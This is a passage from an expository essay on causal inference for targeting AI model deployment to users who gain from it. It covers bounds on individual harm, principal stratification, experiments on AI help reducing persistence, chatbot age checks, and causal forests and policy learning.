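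Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that limits of this kind are the tightest possible. If μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) are the pass rates without and with the assistant among people with traits x, the share harmed is at least E[max(−τ(X), 0)] and at most E[min(μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X))]. A bigger trial makes the estimates of these limits more precise but does not bring the limits closer together. They meet only if, for almost every kind of person, the outcome is certain either with the assistant or without it.

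Knowing more about the students helps narrow down how many could be worse off with the assistant. Suppose half of the group are strong students, whose pass rate rises from 90% to 95%, and half are weak students, whose pass rate rises from 30% to 35%. The overall rates are still 60% and 65%. But at most 5% of the strong students can be worse off, because only 5% fail with the assistant. At most 30% of the weak students can be worse off, because only 30% pass without it. The most students who could be worse off across the whole group therefore falls from 35% to 17.5%.

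Suppose instead that the strong students' pass rate falls from 90% to 80% while the weak students' rate rises from 30% to 50%. The overall rates are again 60% and 65%, but now the assistant must harm at least 10% of the strong students. That is 5% of all students, and the upper limit is 25%. The formula's lower limit rises above zero only when some kind of user has a negative conditional effect. A trial on its own therefore cannot prove that an assistant harms individuals unless it finds a group that does worse on average with the assistant.

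The best rule in this last example is to serve only the weak students. As many as 30% of them could still fail because of the assistant, and as many as 10% of the strong students could have passed only with it. The rule could therefore give the wrong option to anywhere from 0 to 20% of all students. Kallus shows that this uncertainty is typical. It is always possible that the best rule gives everyone the right option, but researchers can almost never prove that it does.

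### Whether individual harm should change the decision

Researchers disagree about whether a decision-maker should care how many people are harmed if the group gains overall. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that the number matters a great deal. They imagine a drug trial in which 10% of patients die in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug may have no effect on survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If it also relieved pain, most patients would happily take it in the first case, but many would refuse it in the second.

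Mueller and Pearl also show that researchers can sometimes tell such cases apart from what happens when people choose for themselves. In another invented example, 49% of men in a trial survive with a drug and 21% survive without it, while a survey of men who made their own choice finds that 70% survived. The share of men who would survive under at least one option can't be more than 49% + 21% = 70%, and it reaches 70% only if no man would survive under both. So the drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Women have the same trial results, but only 40% of them survive when they choose for themselves, from which Mueller and Pearl calculate that the drug kills none of them.

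A provider could try something similar by combining data from a trial of an assistant with the exam results of students who chose whether to use it. But the method assumes that the people in both sets of data are alike and that a person's outcome is the same whether they chose the option or were assigned it. Dawid and Senn think this very unlikely in practice. They cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, which had two parts with nearly identical designs. Patients taking the same drug had different outcomes in the two parts.

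Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the example doesn't need individual effects at all. The survey adds information about what each man would choose, which is an ordinary trait. Among men who would refuse the drug, 70% survive without it and none survive with it. The figures are reversed among men who would take it. A doctor who asked each man what he wanted would know whom to treat. Sarvet and Stensrud prove more generally that when researchers can properly combine the two kinds of data, they can show that a treatment harms some individuals exactly when they can show average harm among those who would choose it or those who would refuse it. This seems to settle how to detect harm, but it leaves open how much weight that harm should get.

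Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, let a decision-maker count harm more heavily than missed benefit, as the medical principle "do no harm" seems to require. Suppose each person helped counts as 1 and each person harmed as w, and ignore the cost of the assistant. If h is the share harmed, the share helped is τ + h, so serving the group is worth

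(τ + h) − wh = τ − (w − 1)h

When harm and benefit count equally (w = 1), the share of members harmed, h, does not affect the result. When harm counts double, serving the group whose pass rate rises from 60% to 65% is worth 5 − h percentage points. The provider should therefore serve this group if the assistant harms fewer than 5% of its members, but the trial shows only that the share is between 0 and 35%.

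Ben-Michael and colleagues propose a cautious method for cases where the share of people harmed is unknown. They calculate the most each rule could lose compared with a reference policy, then choose the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. The answer can depend on the reference policy. If the provider compares each option with giving nobody access, it should withhold the assistant, because serving the group could turn out 30 points worse. If it compares them with giving everybody access, it should serve the group, because withholding could turn out 5 points worse. When the researchers applied their method to a risky heart procedure, the rules also varied substantially with the weights and the reference policy. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, object that the method gives analysts one more subjective choice, which they would not face if they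 judged policies by average outcomes.

Dawid and Senn object more bluntly that treating everyone whose conditional effect is positive leads to the most recoveries, so any approach that recommends something else will lead to fewer. In Mueller and Pearl's example, a doctor who counted harm three times as much as benefit and didn't know what a man would choose would withhold the drug, and 21% of men would survive instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided". Their argument is strong for anyone who thinks every recovery counts the same, but people who weigh harm more heavily reject that premise.

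Sarvet and Stensrud, who say they are not promoting either approach, raise two problems that don't depend on this assumption. First, nobody finds out which patients a treatment harmed, so nobody can check whether a policy based on individual harm achieved its aim. Second, they doubt that medical ethics requires such a policy. A doctor can meet the normal standard of care by using a treatment that did as well as the alternative in trials, even though some patients might have done better on the alternative.

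Another worry is that unequal weights lead to absurd choices. Gelman and Mikhaeil, in *Russian roulette* (2024), consider someone who must choose between a gun with a 1-in-6 chance of killing them and one with a 1-in-7 chance. If being saved by the safer gun counts half as much as being saved by the other, and the outcomes with the two guns are independent, the more dangerous gun scores higher. One of their remedies is to treat each person's outcome as random. Whether a player dies depends on the spin of the cylinder, so there is no fixed type of person whom the safer gun would kill.

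Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the absurdity comes from the setting. They apply the same numbers to a judge who can release an arrested person or demand cash bail, where 83% of those released and 86% of those given bail would avoid rearrest. The judge might reasonably prefer release, because bail restricts people's liberty and could itself lead to some rearrests. They also prove that unequal weights satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided preferences cover both of a person's possible outcomes, not just the one that happens.

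*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) shows that ranking more than two treatments by the harm they do can go in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. This can't happen to a provider choosing only between access and no access, but it might happen to one that also considers a redesigned assistant.

In selective deployment, both sides would refuse to serve a group that loses on average, because if harm counts at least as much as benefit, τ − (w − 1)h can be positive only when τ is. Giving harm extra weight can therefore only shrink the served group. Both sides would also agree to serve a group whose average gain is large enough. In the drug example, the trial alone shows that h is at most 21%, so if harm counts double, treatment is worth at least 28 − 21 = 7 points and both sides would treat. They could disagree about the group whose pass rate rises by 5 points, where the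 provider has to decide how much worse it is to cause one student to fail than to withhold help that would have let another pass.

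## What a rule can use to tell users apart

The second premise, that a provider can recognise the users who gain before giving them access, is doubtful if those users differ from the ones who lose mainly in how they use the assistant. For example, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues, reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States.

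### Harm that varies with use

In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Those in the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Nobody's pay depended on being right, and anyone could skip a problem, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The second experiment repeated the first with a short pretest, and the third used reading questions. The table shows the shares of the final three problems that people solved and skipped.

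| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2. Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and reaching 3 was much easier with AI. They lost 25% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on the pretest instead, and the harm shrank to 0.06, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

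At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The pretest figures below are approximate and come from subtracting the average changes the researchers report.

| Reported use | People | Pretest | Final problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Not at all | 37 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
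| Control group | 277 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Even taken at face value, the table doesn't show anyone gaining from the AI, because the people who wanted hints did no better than the control group. It therefore doesn't show that a rule giving the assistant only to people who want hints, and not to those who want answers, would benefit the people who get it.

The non-users' scores suggest that the comparison isn't fair either. Non-users scored 0.12 higher than the control group, and the assistant can hardly be the reason, since they didn't use it. More likely, people who turn down an easy answer are more able or more determined than average. The control group includes such people, but also others who would have copied answers if they could. Liu and colleagues warn that the breakdown is not necessarily causal. They also asked the question after the final problems, when people who had just done badly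 may have been more willing to admit to copying.

A rule could use a baseline trait such as the pretest score, but these groups' scores differed by no more than chance would easily produce (p = 0.306). Three easy fraction problems may be a poor measure of whatever makes people refuse help, and a provider would need a better one.

### Comparing people of the same latent type

A fairer comparison would match the people who asked for answers with people in the control group who would have asked for answers if offered the assistant. Frangakis and Rubin proposed this kind of comparison in 2002 and called it principal stratification. In the notation of *Beyond principal ignorability* (2026), a person's type is the pair (D(1), D(0)). Here D(1) is how the person would use the assistant if offered it, and D(0) is how they would use it if not. Nobody can observe both values for the same person, so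 the type is latent. But the offer can't change a person's type, so *Hard, harder, hardest* treats latent types like baseline traits in the analysis.

If each person either uses the assistant or doesn't, there are four types of people. Compliers use it only if offered it, always-takers use it whether or not it is offered, never-takers never use it, and defiers use it only if it is not offered. Researchers usually assume that there are no defiers (monotonicity) and that the offer has no effect on people whose use it doesn't change (the exclusion restriction). The average effect on compliers is then the offer's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on use, as *Partial identification of principal causal effects under violations of principal ignorability* (2024) explains. In the second fraction experiment, the offer lowered scores by 0.06 and raised use from 0% to 88%, assuming that nobody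 in the control group used the assistant. The average effect on those who used it was therefore about −0.07.

A provider would want to separate the hint-seekers from the answer-seekers, but the data don't determine how each type would have scored without the assistant. Under the exclusion restriction, the non-users would have averaged 0.89 even without access to it. The control group averaged 0.77, so the other two types together must have averaged about 0.75 without the assistant, but many pairs of scores fit that average.

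| Hint-seekers without AI | Answer-seekers without AI | Effect on hint-seekers | Effect on answer-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.06 | −0.13 |
| 0.76 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.71 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

The assistant may have helped the hint-seekers, left them unaffected, or harmed them more than it harmed the people who copied.

Researchers can choose between these possibilities by adding an assumption called principal ignorability. *Estimation of heterogeneous principal effects under principal ignorability* (2026) describes it as requiring baseline traits rich enough that people who share them would have the same average outcomes whatever their type. That looks doubtful here. The non-users' pretest scores were close to the control group's, so the assumption implies that they would have scored roughly 0.77 without access, and that access raised their scores by 0.12 even though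 they never used the assistant. Unless that gap arose by chance, either principal ignorability or the exclusion restriction must be wrong.

Another approach is to randomise how people use AI. In *AI and College Student Learning*, researchers randomly assigned 660 students on introductory science courses to no use, brief use or engaging use of ChatGPT for a quiz. More than half of those assigned to use AI did not comply. Among students who complied, brief use lowered quiz grades and engaging use raised them by a sizeable amount. Because the instructions were assigned at random, this is better evidence than self-reports that the manner of use matters. But the students who complied with one instruction may differ from those who complied with the other. Those who complied with either AI instruction also used ChatGPT for the quiz itself, so their grades don't show what they could do without it.

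Knowing the effect on each latent type would still not give a provider a rule for choosing users. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* quotes Stensrud and Dukes's objection that these types "are not observable when the [treatment] decision is made". In a panel discussion published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, the statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen said that no one can identify the members of such a type in the next population either, though he finds compliers less of a problem than other types.

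Types matter to a rule only as far as baseline traits predict them. If P(u | x) is the share of people with traits x who are of type u, and τᵤ(x) is the average effect on those people, then

τ(x) = Σᵤ P(u | x) τᵤ(x)

Suppose that in the invented exam case, the 300 people who gain would ask for hints and the 700 who lose would ask for answers. The provider then needs to select users by a trait that raises the share of hint-seekers among those it serves from 30% to more than 43%. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) studies how to learn rules when the types can't be observed directly and principal ignorability may fail. Its maximin approach picks the rule with the best worst case.

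### What a provider could ask or look up

The easiest way to tell users apart is to ask how they intend to use the assistant, but their answers may be a poor guide even when they have no reason to lie. Stanford researchers surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented AI characters, and 244 of them also donated their chats. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), just under 12% gave companionship as their main motive, but more than 80% of the donated chat sessions centered on emotional and social support. Donors may not be typical users, and someone who came for entertainment may end up seeking support, but a rule based on stated motives would have missed much of this use.

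The same survey measured the size of people's offline social networks, which a provider could ask about beforehand. Among people with smaller networks, heavy chatbot use was associated with lower well-being. This is only a correlation, like the link between heavy use and loneliness in Fang and colleagues' trial, so it can't justify a rule.

When access depends on an answer, people have a reason to give the answer that gets them access. Suppose the provider in the exam case asks, "Will you use this for hints or for answers?" and serves everyone who replies "hints". If all 1,000 people are truthful, the rule produces the full average gain of 1.2 points per head. If half of the answer-seekers say "hints", the provider serves 350 losers along with the 300 gainers, and the average gain falls to 0.15. It reaches zero when 400 of the 700 answer-seekers (57%) misreport. A trial in which the answer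 had no consequences would not reveal this misreporting, so the provider should test the question under the conditions in which it will use it.

Past performance is harder to fake, at least upward, because a weak student can't pass a test at will. A strong student can fail one on purpose, so a rule that serves strong students is safer from manipulation than one that serves weak students. Schools and employers can often use records they already hold, but a consumer chatbot company would have to collect them. Past performance seemed to predict which of the Kenyan businesses gained, but earlier grades did not predict which of the Turkish pupils would.

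Usage logs are better evidence than stated intentions because they record what people do, but a new user has none. A provider can borrow logs from another product or wait until the user has some history. Logs are also the most intrusive source. In October 2026, American state attorneys general told the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy that the company's chat histories include mental health disclosures and can hold enough detail to identify people even without their names (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Data collected for one purpose can also pass to another company. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that will receive users' information along with the platform if the court approves the sale. The sale excludes the accounts of under-18s, but the states think the company probably recorded many minors as adults.

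The provider could instead leave the choice to users, who know things about themselves that no record contains. Users already had this choice in the fraction experiments. Liu and colleagues told people in the AI group to use the assistant however they liked, and 12% chose not to use it, but the average loss was still 0.06. Users are also poor judges of their own gain. The Turkish pupils who learned less did not think they had, and in another trial software developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

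A stated preference may still be useful as one trait among others. Researchers could ask everyone before a trial whether they want the assistant, randomise access regardless of the answer, and compare the effects on those who said yes with the effects on those who said no. The doctor in Sarvet and Stensrud's reply used preference in the same way, by asking each man whether he wanted the drug.

### Giving access first and deciding later

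A provider that can't predict how people will use an assistant could give it to everyone, watch how they use it, and withdraw it from those who use it badly. Statisticians call this kind of rule an adaptive intervention or a dynamic treatment regime. It still meets the requirement for baseline traits, because what someone did in the first two weeks comes before the decision about the third week.

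Users can be harmed while the provider is still learning who benefits. Suppose the exam case is a ten-week course in which gains and losses build up evenly, and that after two weeks the logs correctly identify 80% of gainers and 80% of losers. Everyone has access for the first two weeks, which produces an average loss of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 points per user. Only those identified as gainers have access for the remaining eight, which produces an average gain of 0.54 × 0.8 = 0.43 points. The net gain is 0.25 points, less than half of what the same accuracy would yield from the start. If the provider needs nearly four weeks to tell users apart, the net gain is zero.

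Real harm may not build up so evenly. The losses in the fraction experiments appeared after a single session of 10 to 15 minutes, which leaves little time to observe users. Those participants had also just lost the assistant without warning. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel harder by comparison. If so, withdrawing the assistant would put users through the same change that harmed participants in the experiments.

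Testing such a rule takes more than one randomisation. If a provider withdraws the assistant from everyone who copies answers and later compares them with those who kept it, it is comparing copiers with hint-seekers again. A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART) avoids this in the following way:

1. Researchers randomly give half of the participants access.
2. After two weeks, they use the logs to find the people with access who mostly ask for answers.
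3. They randomly choose half of these people to lose access and let the other half keep it. Everyone else with access keeps it.
4. The difference between the two halves shows whether withdrawal helps people who copy.
5. To value the whole rule, researchers combine the people who lost access in step 3 with those who never copied, counting the former twice because they stand in for all copiers. They compare this average with that of the people who never had access.

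The final comparison is the one that matters for an assistant that does harm on average, because withdrawal could help copiers and the rule could still be worse than never offering the assistant. The second randomisation also includes fewer people. In a trial of 4,000, with 2,000 given access and 61% of them asking for answers as in the fraction experiment, step 3 would have 610 people in each group. With an SD of 10 points, the standard error of the difference between those groups would be 0.57 points, compared with 0.32 for the first randomisation.

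Some products already respond to behaviour more mildly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders that point teenagers to Study Mode, which guides them through a problem in steps, when they seem to be taking a shortcut on homework. OpenAI reports "promising gains" from early evaluation of tools like Study Mode but gives no results for the reminders. In tests for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, a "Show me the answer" option let students skip the tutoring.

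### Age checks as a rule already in force

Chatbot companies already apply one targeting rule on a very large scale by treating minors differently from adults. Age is a true baseline trait, but people can lie about it, so some companies estimate it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses account age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. Most of these signals build up only after someone starts using ChatGPT. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it applies the protections for minors, and adults can regain full access by submitting a selfie to an identity-checking service. Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed everyone it believes to be under 18 in ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter limits on sensitive content as well as the homework reminders.

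The rule mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which gets some of its funding from AI companies, registered test accounts as adults and found that they never switched to the teen version over many days, even after testers said they were 13. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have been stuck in teen mode and are unhappy about the privacy they would have to give up to get out.

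Even a low error rate among adults would affect many people, because adults far outnumber minors. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users. If the system correctly identified 88 million of 100 million minors and wrongly flagged 5% of 900 million adults (an invented rate), 45 million adults would be in the teen version, about a third of its users.

Character.AI's rule withholds more. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, users under 18 have been unable to hold open-ended chats with the company's characters since 25 November 2025. The state attorneys general object that the rule covers only minors the company correctly identifies, that minors can get around it, and that it is voluntary, so a buyer could drop it. The company says the buyer is committed to its safety standards. A hearing on the sale is scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

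OpenAI's and Character.AI's announcements cite no trial showing that chatbots affect minors and adults differently. OpenAI points to research on child development, which finds that teenagers differ from adults in impulse control, perception of risk and sensitivity to their peers. These findings make it plausible that chatbots affect the two groups differently, but the research didn't measure that difference. Character.AI acted after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children (Fortune, 2025). One alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 14-year-old boy's suicidal thoughts. The Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen launch, but it measured the chatbot's replies, not their effects on teenagers.

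There are good reasons to protect minors without waiting for a trial. Suicide is too rare for a trial of a few thousand people to detect a change, and few ethics boards would let researchers randomly expose teenagers to a suspected danger. These reasons support precaution, but they don't show that adults benefit from the same chatbot. For more common outcomes, such as sleep, loneliness or school marks, companies could gather evidence cheaply. OpenAI introduced the teen features gradually. If a company randomly chooses which accounts get such features first, it can compare teenagers with and without them until everyone has them.

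## Methods for finding the users who benefit

A randomised trial records some of each participant's baseline traits, whether they had access, and an outcome such as an exam mark. An analyst can use these records to estimate the conditional effect τ(x) and serve everyone for whom the estimate is positive, or can search directly for the targeting rule that would have raised marks most, without estimating τ(x). The third premise, that a provider can find the users who benefit from data, holds only if one of these methods works in a trial of realistic size.

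### Multiplying access by a trait

The simplest estimate of τ(x) comes from a regression that multiplies access by a trait. Let A be 1 for people with access and 0 for everyone else, and let X be a pretest mark out of 100. The analyst fits

Y = a + bA + cX + dAX

and reads off the effect of access at each pretest mark as b + dX. If b is −5.9 and d is 0.1, access costs someone with a pretest mark of 50 about 0.9 points and helps anyone who scored above 59. The candidate rule is then to serve people above 59.

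Estimating how an effect differs between groups takes a lot of data, even when the groups are defined by one trait. In the invented trial of 4,000 people, the average effect has a standard error of 0.32 points, but the difference in effect between two equal halves of the sample has a standard error of 0.63. Researchers would need four times as many people to estimate the difference as precisely as the average.

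The regression becomes unreliable when there are many traits. Twenty yes-or-no traits give 20 terms that multiply a trait by access, another 190 if pairs of traits matter, and over a million possible kinds of user. An analyst who leaves out most of these terms will miss users who benefit but can be identified only by a combination of traits, while including every term will mostly fit noise. The regression also models the effect of access as a straight line in each trait, so it would miss the pattern if an assistant helped average students but harmed weak and strong ones.

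### An outcome that averages to the effect

Machine-learning programs can search through many traits and combinations, but they normally learn by comparing their predictions with known answers, and nobody knows any individual effect. Analysts can get around this by replacing each person's mark with a number that averages to the effect. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, give this transformed outcome as

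Y* = Y × (A − p) / (p(1 − p))

where p is the probability of getting access. Among people with traits x, a share p have access and each contributes Y/p. The rest contribute −Y/(1 − p). The shares cancel the divisions, which leaves the average mark with access minus the average mark without it, and that is τ(x).

When p is one half, the formula doubles the marks of people with access, and doubles and negates everyone else's. Suppose two users have the same traits, but one has access and scores 62, while the other does not and scores 58. Their transformed outcomes are +124 and −116, which average +4, the difference between their marks. No one gains 124 points, so neither number measures the effect of access on that user.

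Such large numbers make the method noisy. Suppose that 100 people with the same traits all score 60 with or without the assistant, so its effect is zero, and that 55 of them happen to have access. Their transformed outcomes average (55 × 120 − 45 × 120)/100 = +12 points. Comparing the mean scores of people with and without access would correctly give zero. Athey and Imbens (2015) call this inefficiency the method's main drawback in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*.

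The doubly robust version removes most of the noise by first predicting each person's mark with access, μ̂₁(x), and without it, μ̂₀(x). Imai gives the formula, here labelled Γ:

Γ = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x) + (A − p)/(p(1 − p)) × (Y − the prediction for the option the person had)

Suppose a model predicts that both users would score 59 with access and 60 without.

| User | Mark | Transformed outcome | Doubly robust version |
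|---|---|---|---|
| With access | 62 | +124 | −1 + 2 × (62 − 59) = +5 |
| Without access | 58 | −116 | −1 − 2 × (58 − 60) = +3 |
| Average | | +4 | +4 |

The average is the same, but the individual numbers are far smaller. In the invented trial, their standard deviation would be about 20 points instead of about 120. "Doubly robust" means that the average is right, at least in large samples, if either the predictions or the probabilities of access are right. In a trial the researchers set those probabilities, so poor predictions add noise but no bias, as long as each person's prediction comes from a model trained on other people's data.

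### Causal trees and forests

A causal tree sorts people into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions about their traits, such as "Was the pretest mark above 60?" At each step, the program tries every trait and every cut-off. In a basic version, it picks the split that maximises

(n₁n₂/n) × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two new groups, n is their total, and τ̂₁ and τ̂₂ are their estimated effects. It then splits each new group in the same way until it reaches a stopping rule. Because the formula squares the difference, it takes no notice of sign. Two groups that lose 0.3 and 1.5 points look just as worth separating as one that gains 0.6 and one that loses 0.6, although only the second pair is of any use to the provider of a harmful assistant.

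The program picks splits where effects look different, and some of those differences are due to chance. If it then estimates the effects from the same people, the estimates will be too extreme. Athey and Imbens address this with "honest" splitting, which uses half of the data to choose the groups and the other half to estimate the effect in each. In their simulations, 90% confidence intervals from ordinary causal trees contained the true effect only 80% to 85% of the time, compared with 89% to 90% for honest trees. But the ordinary trees, which could use all the data for both steps, had 7% to 24% less squared error.

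An honest tree can still be unreliable for some kinds of user. Cattaneo and colleagues studied trees in the easiest setting, a randomised trial in which the effect is the same for everyone. They proved that the program will quite often split off a tiny group at the edge of a trait's range, where a few unusual marks can swing the average. The estimate for that group can be badly wrong, and the worst error may shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size, even with honest splitting. The average error over all users stays small, so an analyst could miss the problem. The proof covers trees with no minimum group size. Most software sets a minimum, which helps, but researchers don't yet know how well such trees perform in general. This matters for targeting because the users a provider most wants to serve may well have extreme traits.

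Single trees also change a lot when the data change a little. A causal forest grows many trees, each on a random part of the data, and averages their estimates. Wager and Athey (2015) proved in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* that, in large enough samples, a forest gives valid confidence intervals for τ(x) at a given x. Their conditions include honest trees, effects that vary smoothly with the traits, and splits that leave at least a fixed share of people on each side. The last condition rules out the tiny groups in Cattaneo and colleagues' proof.

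The sample needed can be very large. In one of Wager and Athey's simulated trials, with 5,000 people, the effect depended on two traits. With only those traits in the data, 95% intervals covered the true effect 97% of the time. When six irrelevant traits were added, coverage fell to 90%. Wager and Athey also warn that forests tend to flatten the peaks of τ(x), especially near the edge of the data. If only a small group benefits, a forest may average its gain with the losses of similar users and fail to detect the benefit.

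Honest splitting is the default in widely used forest software, but it can make estimates less accurate. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) compared forests with and without it on 7,500 benchmark datasets. Honesty worked reasonably well when differences in effect were small or hard to detect. When differences were large, honest forests could need up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of the others, because honesty left fewer people for learning which traits mattered. A provider has less need for honesty inside the forest if it will test its final rule on data that weren't used to build it, but it still needs honesty to trust the forest's own confidence intervals.

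### Meta-learners

A meta-learner is a recipe for turning any ordinary prediction program into an estimator of τ(x). Imai describes four common ones.

| Recipe | How it estimates τ(x) | Weakness in small samples |
|---|---|---|
| S-learner | Fit a single model that predicts marks from traits and access, then compare its predictions with and without access | Access usually matters much less than earlier marks, so the model may all but ignore it |
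| T-learner | Fit one model to people with access and another to people without, then subtract | The errors of the two models add up and can look like differences in effect, above all when one group is small |
| X-learner | Fit both models, use them to fill in the mark each person would have had under the other option, then model the differences | Errors in the filled-in marks carry over into the effects |
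| R-learner | Subtract each person's expected mark and probability of access, then find the effect that best explains what remains | Little signal remains, so the penalty that keeps the estimate stable can flatten real differences |

None of these methods is best in every case, and they produce formulas that few people could read. A school or an employer might want a rule it can explain. In *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, Huang, Tang and Kenney (2026) suggest fitting any flexible model and then growing a small tree to predict that model's estimates. The first step smooths out much of the noise that makes single trees unstable. They prove that the method finds the right groups as the sample grows, but the proof assumes that distinct groups exist, and a provider doesn't know whether they do.

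### Choosing the rule directly

A rule needs only the sign of τ(x), so estimating its size for every kind of user may be wasted effort. On the direct route, the analyst first fixes a limited class of rules, for example all those of the form "serve people whose pretest mark is above c". For each rule, the analyst adds up the doubly robust outcomes of the people it would serve and divides by the number of people in the whole trial. The result estimates the rule's value relative to no deployment, E[π(X)τ(X)]. The analyst then picks the rule with the highest estimate:

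π̂ = the rule π in the class that maximises (1/n) Σ π(xᵢ)Γᵢ

The class of rules has to be limited because an unrestricted search would choose the rule that serves exactly the people whose Γ is positive. Suppose the assistant has no effect on anyone and Γ follows a bell curve centered on zero with an SD of 20. That rule would appear to gain about 8 points per person, all of it noise. Imai mentions rules that compare a weighted sum of traits with a threshold as one suitable class, and notes that analysts can add budget limits or fairness requirements.

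Manski (2004) proposed judging methods like this by their regret, the value of the best rule in the class minus the value of the rule the method picks. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) proved a bound on regret for rules chosen by maximising estimated value. Athey and Wager (2021) obtained similar bounds with doubly robust outcomes, including for data collected outside trials. The bounds shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size and grow with the flexibility of the class.

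A simple version shows how such a bound works. Write V for a rule's true value, V̂ for its estimated value and π* for the best rule in the class. Suppose the trial is large enough that every estimate in the class is within ε of the truth. Then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε ≥ V̂(π*) − ε ≥ V(π*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the analyst chose the rule with the highest estimate, π̂. This rule is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one.

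This method guarantees a rule close to the best one in the class, but not a rule that is better than serving nobody. If the best rule is worth 0.54 points per head and ε is 0.5, the chosen rule is worth at least 0.54 − 2(0.5) = −0.46 points, so it could do harm. A trial four times as large would halve ε, but the guaranteed gain would still be only 0.04 points. If no group gains, the best rule is to serve nobody, which has an estimated value of zero. With ε at 0.5, a rule that does nearly 0.5 points of harm per head could by chance have an estimated value slightly above zero, and the method would then pick it. If the class leaves out the option of serving nobody, even the best rule in it may be harmful.

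### Judging a ranking

Both routes can produce a score, a number computed from baseline traits that ranks users by how much they should gain. Analysts can't check the score against individual effects, so they check it against group averages. They sort the people in the held-out data by score, divide them into groups such as fifths, and compare people with and without access within each group. If the score works, the average effect should rise from the lowest-scoring group to the highest.

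In small trials the results can be erratic. Imai applies the check to an American programme that gave disadvantaged workers a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months. The trial had 722 participants, a third of whom were held out for testing. With scores from a causal forest, the programme raised the highest fifth's earnings by about $7,200 a year (95% interval $1,200 to $13,200). But the lowest fifth appeared to gain $3,400, more than any of the three fifths in between. With scores from BART, another tree-based method, the highest fifth gained $2,600 and every fifth's interval included zero. Each fifth of the held-out group contained only about 48 people, so whether anyone seemed worth selecting could depend on the choice of method.

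A curve shows what happens as the provider serves more people, starting with those who have the highest scores. The figures below are for an invented score in the exam case.

| Share served | Effect in the fifth just added | Average effect in the served group | Points per head of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.40 |
| 40% | +0.7 | +1.35 | +0.54 |
| 60% | −1.0 | +0.57 | +0.34 |
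| 80% | −2.2 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| 100% | −4.0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The provider should stop at 40%, where the last column peaks. The average effect in the served group is still positive at 60%, but only because the gains in the first two fifths outweigh the losses in the third. The peak of an estimated curve also tends to look better than it is, because of selection optimism. Correcting for this requires further tools, such as confidence bands that hold for every cut-off at once.

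Yadlowsky and colleagues (2025) summarize a related curve in one number, the rank-weighted average treatment effect (RATE). Their curve shows how far the average effect in the served group exceeds the average in the whole population. Here it starts at 2.0 − (−0.9) = 2.9 points and falls to zero when everyone has access. A RATE clearly above zero shows that the score ranks people better than chance, but not that anyone gains. If every effect in the table were 2.5 points lower, all five fifths would lose and the RATE would be the same. For an assistant that does harm on average, the provider should look at the last column instead.

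### How much targeting has gained in practice

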